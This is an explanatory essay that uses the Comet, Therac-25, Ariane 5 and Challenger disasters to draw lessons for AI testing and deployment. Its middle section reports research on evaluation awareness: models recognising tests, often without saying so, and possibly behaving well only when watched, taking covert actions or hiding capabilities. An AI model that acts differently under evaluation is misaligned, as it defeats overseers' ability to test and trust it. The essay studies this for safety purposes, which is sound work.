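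Yoke Peter first fractured in the roof, near one of two small windows that covered the aerials of a radio direction finder, not at a passenger window. The Court thought the crack most likely began at a bolt hole near the corner of this opening, where experts found signs of fatigue. It might instead have begun at the opposite corner, where a crack about 0.2 inches long had formed during manufacture and workers had drilled a hole at its end to stop it spreading. Yoke Uncle failed at an escape hatch, and nobody knows where Yoke Yoke failed. Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* suggests that the belief that passenger windows failed may have spread because later Comets had oval windows.

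The popular story has some basis. The Court identified the fundamental cause as high stress around the corners of "the windows and other cut-outs", and the test section failed at a cabin window. The forum's test report also traces fatigue cracks to rivet holes at the corners of both windows and hatches. But the problem was local stress, which de Havilland had tried to rule out by testing, and the popular version presents it as a mistake in shape that anyone could have seen.

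Contrary to another common belief, engineers in the 1950s knew about fatigue. Researchers had studied it for about a century, and de Havilland had tested the Comet's wings for it. When the inquiry opened, according to Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter*, the Crown's lawyer cited Nevil Shute's novel *No Highway*, in which a scientist predicts that fatigue will bring down an airliner. But engineers were surprised by how soon fatigue could destroy a cabin. Walker wrote in *Pressure-cabin Fatigue* (1956) that the tests indicated cabin life "could be more critical than had generally been supposed".

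More technical retellings contain errors too. The Failure Knowledge Database, a Japanese collection of engineering failures, places the 18,000-cycle test in the Comet's development, although most of the test took place after the aircraft began carrying passengers. The FAA's page groups a Comet that crashed near Calcutta in 1953 with the aircraft that failed from fatigue, but also states that the official cause has always been a storm.

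The inquiry's findings support the conclusion that careful experts can trust a test that does not represent the product. Someone who has heard only about the square windows may instead conclude that experts overlook elementary flaws, and that careful testing would have saved the aircraft. The analogy with AI depends on the causes of the failure, which a retelling can easily replace with more memorable details.

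### Testing a model that may recognise the test

The parallel between de Havilland's test section and the testing of AI models is the author's own. AI developers test a model before release by giving it tasks and recording what it does, and they assume it will behave much the same with real users. That assumption may fail if the model can distinguish a test from ordinary use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), all the models in its experiments internally distinguished between the two.

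Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, to measure how well models can tell the two apart. They showed the transcripts to 12 models and asked questions about whether each conversation was a test. Because a question that works well on one model may work badly on another, they chose up to five questions for each model from a list of 20. Their score is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

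Li and colleagues found a weakness in their own method. The models judged transcripts partly by which model had written them, and every judge found those by Claude models more like real use. The researchers corrected for this. Their scores also show only what models can recognise when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted or act on it.

Models may also recognise tests without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites figures from the UK's AI Security Institute for Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6. When the institute asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified the test 12.5 percent of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5 percent of the time. Yet the rate of unprompted remarks about being tested fell from 11.0 to 2.3 percent, so counting only those remarks would have made the newer model seem less aware.

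The evidence that awareness changes behaviour is mixed. The same paper reports a 2025 experiment by Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI. When they inserted thoughts about being tested into models' written reasoning, or removed them, the rate of covert actions changed. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' statements about being tested have little effect on what they do. If that holds widely, the distortion may often be small, unlike the fourteenfold gap between de Havilland's test section and Yoke Peter.

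Deckenbach and colleagues reported in 2026 that what a model learns about evaluations in training may make it behave more safely, even if it never mentions a test. If so, this resembles the overloaded cabin more closely, because training has changed the model in a way that improves its test results, as the earlier overloading did to the cabin.

The critical difference from AI is that a fuselage cannot detect a test. De Havilland's test section differed physically from the aircraft in service, and the remedy was to test an unused cabin. An AI developer usually tests the same model that it later releases, and a fresh copy would detect the same clues. The overload made the cabin look better than it was, whereas a model that detects a test might behave well because it is being watched, behave badly because actions in a simulation have no consequences, or hide what it can do. Because the error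 could go in either direction, a developer can't simply subtract a safety margin from the result.

De Havilland relied on a large margin to cover the doubt about its specimen. By contrast, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, at least one outside evaluator of an AI model declined to issue an assessment of the model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

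## Therac-25 and Ariane 5: software moved into a different machine

De Havilland trusted a cabin section that had done well on the ground. The makers of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, and of the Ariane 5 rocket seemed to have better evidence, because they reused some software that had already worked in real use on an older machine. The Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and the first Ariane 5 broke up less than a minute after its engine started on 4 June 1996.

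### How the Therac-25 worked

In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the overdoses from lawsuits and the files of American and Canadian regulators. They could learn little about how the manufacturer, the state-owned Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had developed its software.

The Therac-25 treated cancer in two ways. For shallow tumours, it fired electrons at the patient, using magnets to spread the beam. For deeper tumours, it fired a beam about 100 times stronger at a target, which turned the electrons into X-rays, and a filter then weakened and evened out the rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the path of the beam. It also had a third position, with only a mirror, which let staff line up the patient using ordinary light. The basic hazard was that the strong beam could come on while the turntable was in the wrong position.

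An earlier model, the Therac-20, guarded against this with independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, which are devices that physically prevent a machine from entering a dangerous state. The Therac-20's designers had started from an older machine that hospitals ran without a computer, so the computer only added convenience. AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the start, leaving out some of the hardware protections and relying on software instead. One programmer wrote this software over several years, starting from the program for a still older model, the Therac-6, and borrowing routines from the Therac-20.

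### The fast edit at Tyler

On 21 March 1986, an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, was preparing a man for his ninth treatment. She typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, noticed the slip and quickly corrected it. Leveson and Turner explain what happened inside the machine:

1. When she first reached the bottom of the screen, the program registered her entries as complete and began to set up the beam for X-rays. Setting the magnets that bend the beam took about 8 seconds.
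2. Within those 8 seconds she moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom.
3. One part of the program read the new entry and turned the turntable to the position for electrons.
4. Another part, which controlled the beam, checked for changes only during the first of several short delays within the 8 seconds. It missed her correction and kept the X-ray settings.
5. No part of the program compared the two. The screen showed the corrected prescription and the words "beam ready".

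When the operator turned on the beam, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". It also showed a delivered dose of 6 units of radiation out of the 202 she had ordered. She pressed the "P" key to proceed, and the same thing happened again.

The patient felt as if someone had poured hot coffee on his back. He was getting up to find help when a second dose hit his arm. His doctor had prescribed 180 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation, and later simulations indicated that he had received between 16,500 and 25,000 in less than a second. He died five months later. The beam had been too intense for the chambers that measured it, so their reading was far too low and the display showed an underdose.

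The operator had several reasons to continue. The machine often stopped, and a therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. This stop was only a "pause", which the operator could override with one key, whereas a serious fault required a full reset. A sheet on the side of the machine listed Malfunction 54 as a "dose input 2" error, and the centre had no other information about it. An AECL technician later testified that the error meant a dose either too high or too low. Like the pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX decades later, she was using automation that its maker had not properly explained. Her training had also led her to believe that the many safety mechanisms made an overdose virtually impossible. She could not see or hear the patient, because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken.

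Three weeks later, she made the same quick correction for another patient, who died within a month. This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and worked with her until they could reproduce the malfunction. He had to practise before he could type fast enough to trigger it. An AECL engineer could not reproduce the error until Hager told him that the typing had to be fast.

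The centre had treated more than 500 patients over two years before the first of these accidents. In that time the operator had become faster at using the machine with experience, which may help explain why the fault appeared so late even though the machine had not changed.

### What AECL told the hospitals

The overdose at Tyler was the fourth known. After each of the first three, AECL either denied that its machine could have been responsible or settled on a cause that it could not confirm.

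| Place and date | Estimated dose (rads) | AECL's first explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Marietta, June 1985 | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | The suspected fault was impossible |
| Hamilton, July 1985 | 13,000–17,000 | A faulty switch on the turntable |
| Yakima, December 1985 | Unknown | No malfunction could have done this |
| Tyler, March 1986 | 16,500–25,000 | Perhaps an electrical problem |
| Tyler, April 1986 | About 25,000 | A software fault, after Hager's work |
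| Yakima, January 1987 | 8,000–10,000 | A second software fault |

After the first Tyler accident, Hager asked AECL whether it knew of any other overdoses. By his account, its staff said there had been none, although the company had investigated the one at Hamilton the summer before. The rules of the time required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report such accidents, so the users of the eleven machines heard about them mostly from each other.

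AECL also gave out numbers that made the machine seem very safe. In 1983 its engineers had drawn up a fault tree, a diagram that works back from a possible harm to the events that could cause it, with a probability for each. They put the probability of "computer selects wrong energy" at 10⁻¹¹, or one in 100 billion, and that of "computer selects wrong mode" at 4 × 10⁻⁹, or one in 250 million. Leveson and Turner found no justification for either number. The analysis explicitly excluded remaining programming errors and seems to have covered only computer hardware failures. It therefore didn't count cases where the hardware worked correctly but a programming error made the computer select the wrong mode.

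After the Hamilton accident, AECL changed the turntable switches and claimed that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000, although it could not say for certain what had gone wrong. At Yakima, a woman later developed a burn with parallel stripes, and the staff X-rayed her heating pad to see if its wires matched the pattern. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the promised improvement was one reason they had not suspected an overdose.

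When Leveson returned to the case in *The Therac-25* (2017), she reported that in every software-related accident she had studied over 30 years, someone had used a probability estimate to convince decision makers that the accident could not happen. She prefers the approach of the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only evidence that people can verify. The Navy had lost a submarine every three years on average before the programme began in 1963, and by her account it had since lost none that the programme covered. That record is impressive, though other practices may also have contributed to it. Because her sample consists of accidents, it can't show how often such probability estimates are right.

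### The same fault in the Therac-20

After the second Tyler accident, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago's radiation therapy centre, wondered whether the older Therac-20 had the same problem. His centre used one for teaching, and whenever a new class arrived, the machine blew fuses and tripped breakers up to three times a week, then worked normally for months. Leveson and Turner recount how he traced this to the students' "creative methods of editing" the settings, which triggered the same software fault that had killed the patients in Tyler. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the fault only blew a fuse.

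The fault was already present in the older Therac-20, where hardware interlocks masked it. The Therac-20's record showed only that the software and interlocks were safe together, but AECL could take it as evidence that the software was safe by itself.

It is less clear that reuse caused the deaths. If a programmer had written new software for the Therac-25 and made the same mistake, the patients would have been just as badly hurt. AECL created the hazard when it removed the independent protection, and the software's history may only have made that decision seem reasonable. Nobody has established that the other accidents involved reused code. Leveson and Turner could not determine which software errors, if any, caused the first three, and the last had a different cause.

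### The counter that returned to zero

In January 1987, before AECL's corrections for the Tyler fault were installed, the machine at Yakima overdosed a second patient. The operator had moved the turntable to the mirror position to check the patient's alignment. Before treatment, the program ran a setup routine several hundred times. Each pass added 1 to a variable, and another part of the program checked the turntable whenever that variable was not zero.

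The variable occupied one byte, which can hold whole numbers from 0 to 255, so adding 1 to 255 gave 0 instead of 256. The program therefore skipped the check on every 256th pass. The operator pressed the "set" button during one of those passes, and the beam came on at full power with only the mirror in its path. The patient received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86, and died in April.

AECL corrected the fault by setting the variable to a fixed number instead of incrementing it. But Leveson and Turner argue that repairing one fault after another does not make a machine safe, because "there is always another software bug". Ed Miller of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) drew a similar conclusion. Both software faults occurred only if the operator acted within a very narrow window of time, which testing was unlikely to hit, so the machine itself had to prevent a catastrophe when the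 software failed. The final corrections included a circuit that shut off the beam after a single overly strong pulse, and an independent sensor for the turntable. A consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic had recommended such a sensor in September 1985, before four of the six overdoses.

### A number too large for Ariane 5

The Ariane 5 project reused the inertial reference system from Ariane 4, a navigation unit that measures a rocket's movement and the direction it points. The unit was practically the same on both rockets, especially its software. The inquiry board's findings are in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996).

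One function of the software aligned the unit's sensors before launch. It had no purpose after lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds. On Ariane 4, this let engineers restart the countdown quickly if it stopped in the last few seconds, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature. The project kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software, presumably because nobody wanted to change something that worked.

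The function calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity. It stored this value as a 64-bit floating-point number, a format that can hold very large and very small values, and then converted it to a 16-bit integer, which can only hold values from −32,768 to 32,767.

Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. Suppose that the value grew by 220 every second on Ariane 4 and by 1,100 on Ariane 5. These figures are invented, but they show how the same code could work on one rocket and fail on the other:

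| Seconds after lift-off | Value on Ariane 4 | Value on Ariane 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,200 | 11,000 |
| 20 | 4,400 | 22,000 |
| 30 | 6,600 | 33,000 (does not fit) |
| 40 | 8,800 | Already failed |

On Ariane 4, the value is still far below the limit when the function switches off, but on Ariane 5 it passes the limit after about 30 seconds. The actual failure also came about 30 seconds after lift-off, which was 37 seconds after the main engine started.

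The programmers knew that such conversions could fail, and they had protected four of the seven variables they identified as at risk. They left the other three unprotected to use no more than 80 percent of the computer's capacity, reasoning that these values were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. They were right about the horizontal value on Ariane 4. But the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, and the board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the unprotected variables.

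The engineers could also have found the error by testing. They ran many simulations of complete flights, but used a software model of the navigation unit in place of the real one. They had planned to include the real unit but dropped the idea in 1992 for reasons the board accepted as technically valid, such as the limited precision of the test signals. After the accident, engineers ran the software with the trajectory of the failed flight and reproduced the failure.

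### Why the backup failed too

The overflow need not have destroyed the rocket, since the number no longer had any use by then. Unlike the Therac-25, where a counter overflowed without warning and the program skipped a safety check, Ariane 5's computer detected the error, but its response caused the disaster. The specification required the computer to report any such error, store a record of it and shut down its processor. It could not restart in flight because it could no longer work out which way the rocket was pointing.

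Ariane 5 carried a second navigation unit in case the first one failed. It had the same hardware and software and received the same motion, so it shut down too, about 0.05 seconds before the active unit. This left the main computer with no working unit to switch to. It read the active unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned sharply and began to break apart, which triggered its self-destruct system.

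A backup is valuable when the two units fail for unrelated reasons. If each unit had a one in 1,000 chance of a random hardware fault during a flight, the chance of losing both would be 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. But when both units run the same software, a design error that makes one fail will almost certainly make the other fail too. If the flight has a one in 1,000 chance of triggering the error, the chance of losing both units is also about one in 1,000, and the backup makes almost no difference.

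Lions attributes the decision to shut down the processor to the Ariane programme's culture of addressing only random hardware failures. Turning off a part and using the spare makes sense when the part has broken, but here the specification led two healthy units to shut down. The board recommended that sensors keep sending their best estimates after an error, and that engineers assume software is faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct. In its response, *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency promised to stop the alignment function after lift-off and to prevent the processor from shutting down when it detected a fault.

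In the author's own comparison, the same calculation applies when a developer uses one copy of an AI model to check another's work. Two copies can catch each other's occasional slips because their outputs usually vary somewhat at random. They are much less likely to catch an error that comes from their shared training. A different model might do better, but only if it does not have the same weakness.

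### An unwritten condition of use

In both cases, the software relied on a condition that held on the old machine, and people reused it without checking that the condition held on the new one. Ariane's code needed the horizontal value to stay below 32,767. The Therac routines needed hardware that would stop the beam if the program set the machine wrongly. Neither condition was passed on to the next team as a requirement.

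Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, call the Ariane 5 accident a "reuse specification error". They note that an obscure part of a document stated that the value had to fit in 16 bits, but the code did not mention this limit. They recommend writing such a requirement into the code as a precondition, a statement of what must be true before a routine runs. Anyone who reused the routine would then see the limit, and a test could check it automatically.

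Ken Garlington, another software engineer, criticised their article at length, and Jézéquel replied that it had been less ambitious than Garlington assumed. The proposed precondition would have helped only if someone had compared it with the new rocket's trajectory or run a test that included that trajectory, and the project had done neither. If the computer had first checked the condition in flight, it would have detected the same error at the same moment. The inquiry board nevertheless agreed that engineers should declare the limits of critical equipment, and thought that doing so would have revealed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory.

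The dependency in the Therac software was harder to document. The Ariane programmers had examined their variable and decided it was safe, whereas there is no sign that anyone knew the Therac-20 was blowing fuses because of a software fault. AECL could still have recorded that hospitals had only used the routines on machines with hardware interlocks. That record would have given the company a reason to keep the interlocks or test the software without them, though it would not have identified the fault.

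### Distribution shift

AI models can also fail because of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which they were trained or tested and those in which they are used. A distribution describes which inputs occur and how often, and developers usually test a model on examples drawn from the same distribution as its training data. In use, new kinds of input may appear, the mix of familiar kinds may change, or the correct answer to the same input may change.

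Even a change in the mixture of inputs can greatly raise a model's error rate. Imagine a model that reads medical scans. In testing, 99 percent of the scans come from a common type of scanner, and the model gets 0.5 percent of these wrong. The other 1 percent come from a rare type, and it gets half of them wrong. Its overall error rate is 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 50, or about 1 percent. A hospital then buys the model and uses the rare scanner for 40 percent of its patients. The error rate is now 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 50, or about 20 percent, although nobody has changed the model. Similarly, the software on Borger's Therac-20 stayed the same, but the fuses blew when a new class of students changed the mixture of edits.

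The change from Ariane 4 to Ariane 5 resembles distribution shift, because a component that had worked in one range of conditions received values outside it. The similarity is in the cause of the failure, as Bartha's account of analogy requires. The blog post *The role of software in spacecraft accidents*, which summarizes a 2004 paper by Leveson, has already made a similar comparison. It discusses the dangers of reusing code and suggests in an aside that readers also think of transfer learning, in which developers adapt a model trained for one task to another. Many companies now build products on models they did not train, and they may know as little about the original conditions as the Ariane 5 team did.

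In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, and the model did badly in this unfamiliar role. *Project Vend* (2025) describes how it chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers. Employees talked it into discounts, and it gave some items away. When one of them pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the staff discount, it announced that it would end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. The shop lost money. Anthropic speculated that the model's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to requests. If so, a habit that was useful in conversation became a weakness in business, much as Ariane's alignment function kept running after it was no longer needed.

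This explanation is plausible but unproven. The model may simply have been bad at running a shop, and Anthropic later reported better results with newer models and better tools. By contrast, investigators could reproduce the Ariane failure and trace it to a single number conversion.

The most important difference between Ariane 5 and a trained AI model is that Ariane's engineers could have written down the limit. It was a definite number, and anyone who read the code with the new trajectory in mind could have found it. A trained model's developers may not know that it depends on a condition until it fails. They can describe the training data, test the model in new conditions and build detectors for unusual inputs, but none of this gives them a complete list of the conditions under which it works.

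A model may also fail less visibly than Ariane's computer, which reported an error. When a model is given an unfamiliar input, it usually still produces an answer, which may look as confident as any other. However, a model often handles situations that were not in its training data, whereas a signed 16-bit integer can never hold 32,768. Unfamiliar conditions are therefore a reason to test a model again, but they do not make failure certain.

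### What people infer from the Therac-25

The Challenger essay uses the Therac-25 as a precedent because its engineers had replaced hardware protections with code. The essay suggests that a similar failure of AI in diagnosis or robotic surgery could lead to an overhaul of regulation. It points out that the Therac-25 accidents led to international standards for medical software, and argues that AI in medical devices should have to pass the same certification as other products.

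The Therac-25 case supports the comparison well on protection. A hospital that let an AI model set radiation doses and removed the independent limit on the beam would repeat AECL's mistake. However the model worked inside, the danger would come from having nothing else to stop the beam.

The evidence for lasting reform is weaker. Leveson and Turner thought the FDA had responded impressively once it became involved, and the agency later improved its reporting system and extended its guidelines to software. But by 2017, Leveson judged its follow-through weak. Engineers were still replacing hardware protections with software, confidence in reused software was still "rampant", and radiation machines were still overdosing patients.

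## The Challenger shuttle: known damage accepted as normal

Whereas the faults in the Therac-25 and Ariane 5 went unnoticed until they caused harm, engineers found and measured damage to the seals of the space shuttle's booster rockets for more than four years before a seal failed. That failure, on 28 January 1986, caused the shuttle Challenger to break apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing its crew of seven. The astronauts at risk had known the least about the problem. John Young, who headed NASA's astronaut office, later referred to "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about".

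The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident published its report in 1986. The report includes a flight-by-flight record of seal damage and long extracts of testimony, so readers can check many of the conclusions people have since drawn from the case.

### How the joint worked

Each booster was a steel tube of solid fuel. The contractor, Morton Thiokol, shipped it in segments, and workers stacked these at the launch site. The lower rim of one segment, the tang, fitted into a U-shaped groove, the clevis, on the segment below. Two rubber O-rings, each 0.28 inches thick, ran around the booster to close the gap between the metal surfaces. The designers intended this field joint to seal itself:

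1. The fuel ignites, and the pressure inside the booster rises.
2. The hot gas pushes on a layer of putty, which compresses the air between the putty and the first O-ring.
3. The air forces this primary ring into the gap and closes it.
4. If the primary ring fails, the pressure forces the secondary ring into the gap behind it.

Thiokol had based the booster on the Titan III, one of the most reliable solid rockets ever built. But the shuttle's O-ring had to take most of the gas pressure. The Titan's designers had not intended its O-ring to do this, and tightly fitting insulation helped hold back the gas. Thiokol had also made the shuttle's tang longer to fit a second ring, so the joint bent more easily.

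The company assumed that pressure would squeeze the joint tighter. In a 1977 test, engineers pressurized a booster case with water and found that the tang and clevis bent apart. The ring therefore had to seal in the first fraction of a second, before the gap became too wide. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". He wrote two memos, in 1978 and 1979, that his branch chief signed and sent to a superior. In the first, he warned of "catastrophic failure". The Commission found no reply to either memo.

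Cold slowed the seal. A squeezed ring has to spring back to keep touching the metal as the gap opens, and the Presidential Commission found that a ring at 75°F (24°C) does this five times as readily as one at 30°F (−1°C). In Thiokol's 1985 bench tests, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal plates as they moved apart. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

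Shuttles had nevertheless flown safely at 75°F, because gas pressure also pushes the ring into place. This works well only if the gas has room to get behind the ring. A cold ring stays flattened and can fill its groove, leaving no room. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, compared pushing a cold ring into place to trying to push a brick into a crack, and a warm one to a sponge.

At launch, the coldest part of the joint that failed was about 28°F. Cameras recorded puffs of smoke from the joint less than a second after ignition and a flame at 58 seconds. The escaping gas then breached the external fuel tank. The Commission blamed a design that was too sensitive to several conditions, including temperature, the putty and the reuse of segments, which had grown slightly wider with use. Other joints on Challenger were about as cold and as tight, and nobody knows whether they leaked too.

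### Four years of erosion

Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. When it did, they worked out how much damage a ring could withstand.

| Flight | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | 0.053 inches burned off a primary ring | Not raised in the review before the next flight |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Accepted as within a calculated limit |
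| January 1985, at 53°F | Gas passed primary rings and heated a secondary ring | "Not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A primary ring lost 0.171 inches and never sealed; the secondary ring lost 0.032 | A launch constraint, waived for every later flight |

In 1984 Thiokol calculated that erosion could reach at most 0.090 inches. A ring with 0.095 inches removed had held in the laboratory, which left a margin of about 5 percent. Later tests showed that a ring could seal with 0.125 inches missing. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, told the Commission that this was about two and a half times the worst erosion seen in a field joint. But in April 1985 a ring in the joint between a booster and its nozzle had eroded by nearly twice the calculated maximum. Sally Ride, a physicist and astronaut on the Commission, asked Mulloy why he had still trusted the same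 analysis for the field joints.

Mulloy replied that the nozzle ring had probably been faulty from the start. Before each flight, workers pumped air between the two rings to check for leaks, and he thought the putty had hidden this leak because the pressure was too low. The remedy was to use a higher pressure, but the air could also blow holes in the putty that let jets of hot gas reach the rings. As NASA raised the test pressure for nozzle joints from 50 to 100 and then 200 psi, the share of flights with damage in those joints rose from 12 to 56 and then 88 percent. Both organisations knew that the check could cause erosion, but accepted this because they wanted to be certain that the primary ring could seal.

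In December 1982, NASA formally reclassified the joint as one without a dependable backup, because the gap could open too far for the secondary ring to seal. NASA's own rules required a backup, so it approved a waiver in March 1983. Managers continued to assume that the secondary ring would work in all but the worst cases.

Under Marshall's rules, the launch constraint, another formal protection, remained in force until engineers had solved the problem or given sufficient reasons why it would not recur. Mulloy imposed it in July 1985 and waived it for six flights in a row. In December, Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem, although it was still looking for a solution. When the Commission asked Thiokol's Brian Russell why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it."

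### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

The day before the launch, forecasters predicted an overnight low of about 22°F. Thiokol's engineers in Utah were alarmed and arranged a call with NASA. According to testimony to the Presidential Commission, they argued that the primary ring would take longer to seal in the cold, perhaps too long for the secondary ring to help. Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F, the lowest joint temperature on any earlier flight.

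NASA's managers challenged Thiokol's recommendation. When they asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he could not. Someone pointed out that soot had also passed a ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that far more soot had passed on the flight at 53°F, and that it was as black as coal. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing rules, and that the shuttle might have to wait until April. His colleague George Hardy said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice.

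Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to talk privately but took about thirty. Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson repeated their objections until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided in favour of launching, and the company withdrew its objection.

Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and the company could not. The evidence was inconclusive, so the outcome depended on which side had to prove its case.

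The engineers' case had a weakness, because their limit of 53°F was the lowest temperature in their experience, not one at which they knew the seal would fail. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, said he could see why NASA questioned the limit, but not why it would accept a launch below 40°F, the lowest temperature for which he understood the motor to be qualified. The officials who made the final decision never heard about the argument, because the Marshall managers considered it settled at their own level.

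### The flights without damage

The flight records contained better evidence than anyone presented that night. In looking for an effect of temperature, the managers compared only the flights with damage. Damaged field joints had occurred on seven flights, four of them between 53 and 63°F and three between 70 and 75°F, so damage seemed to happen in warm and cold weather alike. The undamaged flights change this picture:

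| Joint temperature | Flights with field-joint damage | Flights without | Share damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 66–70°F | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| 72–75°F | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| 76–81°F | 0 | 5 | 0% |

The table covers 23 flights, because one flight's boosters sank before anyone could inspect them. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights were all among the seven damaged ones would have been 7/23 × 6/22 × 5/21 × 4/20, or about 1 in 250.

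The leak check could have caused some of the damage by leaving holes in the putty, since all four cold flights took place after NASA had raised the check's pressure for field joints to 200 psi. But among the 15 flights checked at that pressure, all four cold ones had damage, compared with two of the eleven warm ones. The chance of this happening at random is about 1 in 90. Both figures somewhat overstate the evidence, since the dividing line between cold and warm was drawn from the same data. Nozzle joints often suffered damage on warm flights too, which made the pattern harder to notice.

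In 1989 the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley fitted a curve to the same 23 flights. They estimated at least a 13 percent chance of catastrophic joint failure at 31°F, compared with about 2 percent at 60°F. No shuttle had flown anywhere near 31°F, so the higher figure is an extrapolation and could be far off. Still, people could have seen before the launch that damage was likely and that the risk of disaster was far from negligible. The Commission concluded that a careful analysis of the flight history would have revealed the connection between joint damage and temperature, and that neither organisation had carried one out.

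### What 24 safe flights could prove

The 24 successful flights Mulloy cited could rule out only very high risks. If each flight has the same chance, p, of ending in disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights is (1 − p)²⁴. This falls to 5 percent when p is 0.117, so at 95 percent confidence the record was compatible with losing up to about 12 percent of flights.

Richard Feynman, another physicist on the Commission, found that managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 and engineers put it at about 1 in 100. *Reflections on safety* (2024), an essay by a former spacecraft test engineer on the OECD's AI policy site, compares both estimates with the final record of two losses in 135 missions.

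| Chance of loss per flight | Chance of 24 safe flights |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (managers) | 99.98% |
| 1 in 100 (engineers) | 79% |
| 2 in 135 (final record) | 70% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% |

A run of 24 safe flights was quite likely under either the managers' or the engineers' estimate of the risk, so it could hardly settle their disagreement. To support the managers' figure at 95 percent confidence from safe flights alone, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss, or one a day for some 820 years. The chance of losing at least two shuttles in 135 missions would have been about one in a million if the managers' figure had been correct, and about 39 percent if the engineers' figure had been. The real risk was not constant, since NASA redesigned the boosters after Challenger and lost Columbia in 2003 for a different reason, but this can hardly explain why the managers' estimate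 was wrong by a factor of more than a thousand.

The calculation also favors Mulloy because it assumes that the next flight will resemble the earlier ones, though none of those 24 took place near 30°F. It also counts a flight with a badly burned ring as a success. Feynman thought such flights were warnings, and compared the decisions to keep flying to "a kind of Russian roulette".

### Whether anyone had to break the rules

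The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied these decisions for her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision* and coined the term "normalization of deviance" for the way an organisation comes to accept departures from its own safety standard because no disaster has followed. According to *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026), her central finding is that this can happen without bad intent. The engineers and managers who approved the launch were competent and sincerely believed it was safe. Vaughan contrasts them with the "amoral calculator", who knowingly violates a safety standard because the benefits seem to outweigh the drawbacks.

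The Commission judged the managers more harshly. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, the Commission concluded that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous, and failed to prevent a predictable accident.

Much of the record fits Vaughan's account. Officials signed the 1983 waiver, engineers presented erosion at flight reviews, and Mulloy had the authority to waive his own launch constraint. But NASA also required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, and the Commission found that Marshall had not done so, which means not everyone followed the rules. Vaughan's explanation can still hold, because people can break a reporting rule without believing that they are endangering anyone.

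The two accounts suggest different remedies. If the managers knowingly risked the crew's lives, NASA could have replaced them and enforced its rules. If they believed the joint was safe, their replacements might have made the same decision, and NASA would have needed to change how it judged evidence and who could stop a launch.

### Agents that act on untrusted text

People have compared AI development with the Challenger disaster for several years. *Reflections on safety* compares the pressure to keep the shuttle on schedule with the race to train larger models. It also compares NASA's poor understanding of the O-rings with developers' poor understanding of their models. Since late 2025, writers have drawn more specifically on Vaughan's concept of the normalization of deviance.

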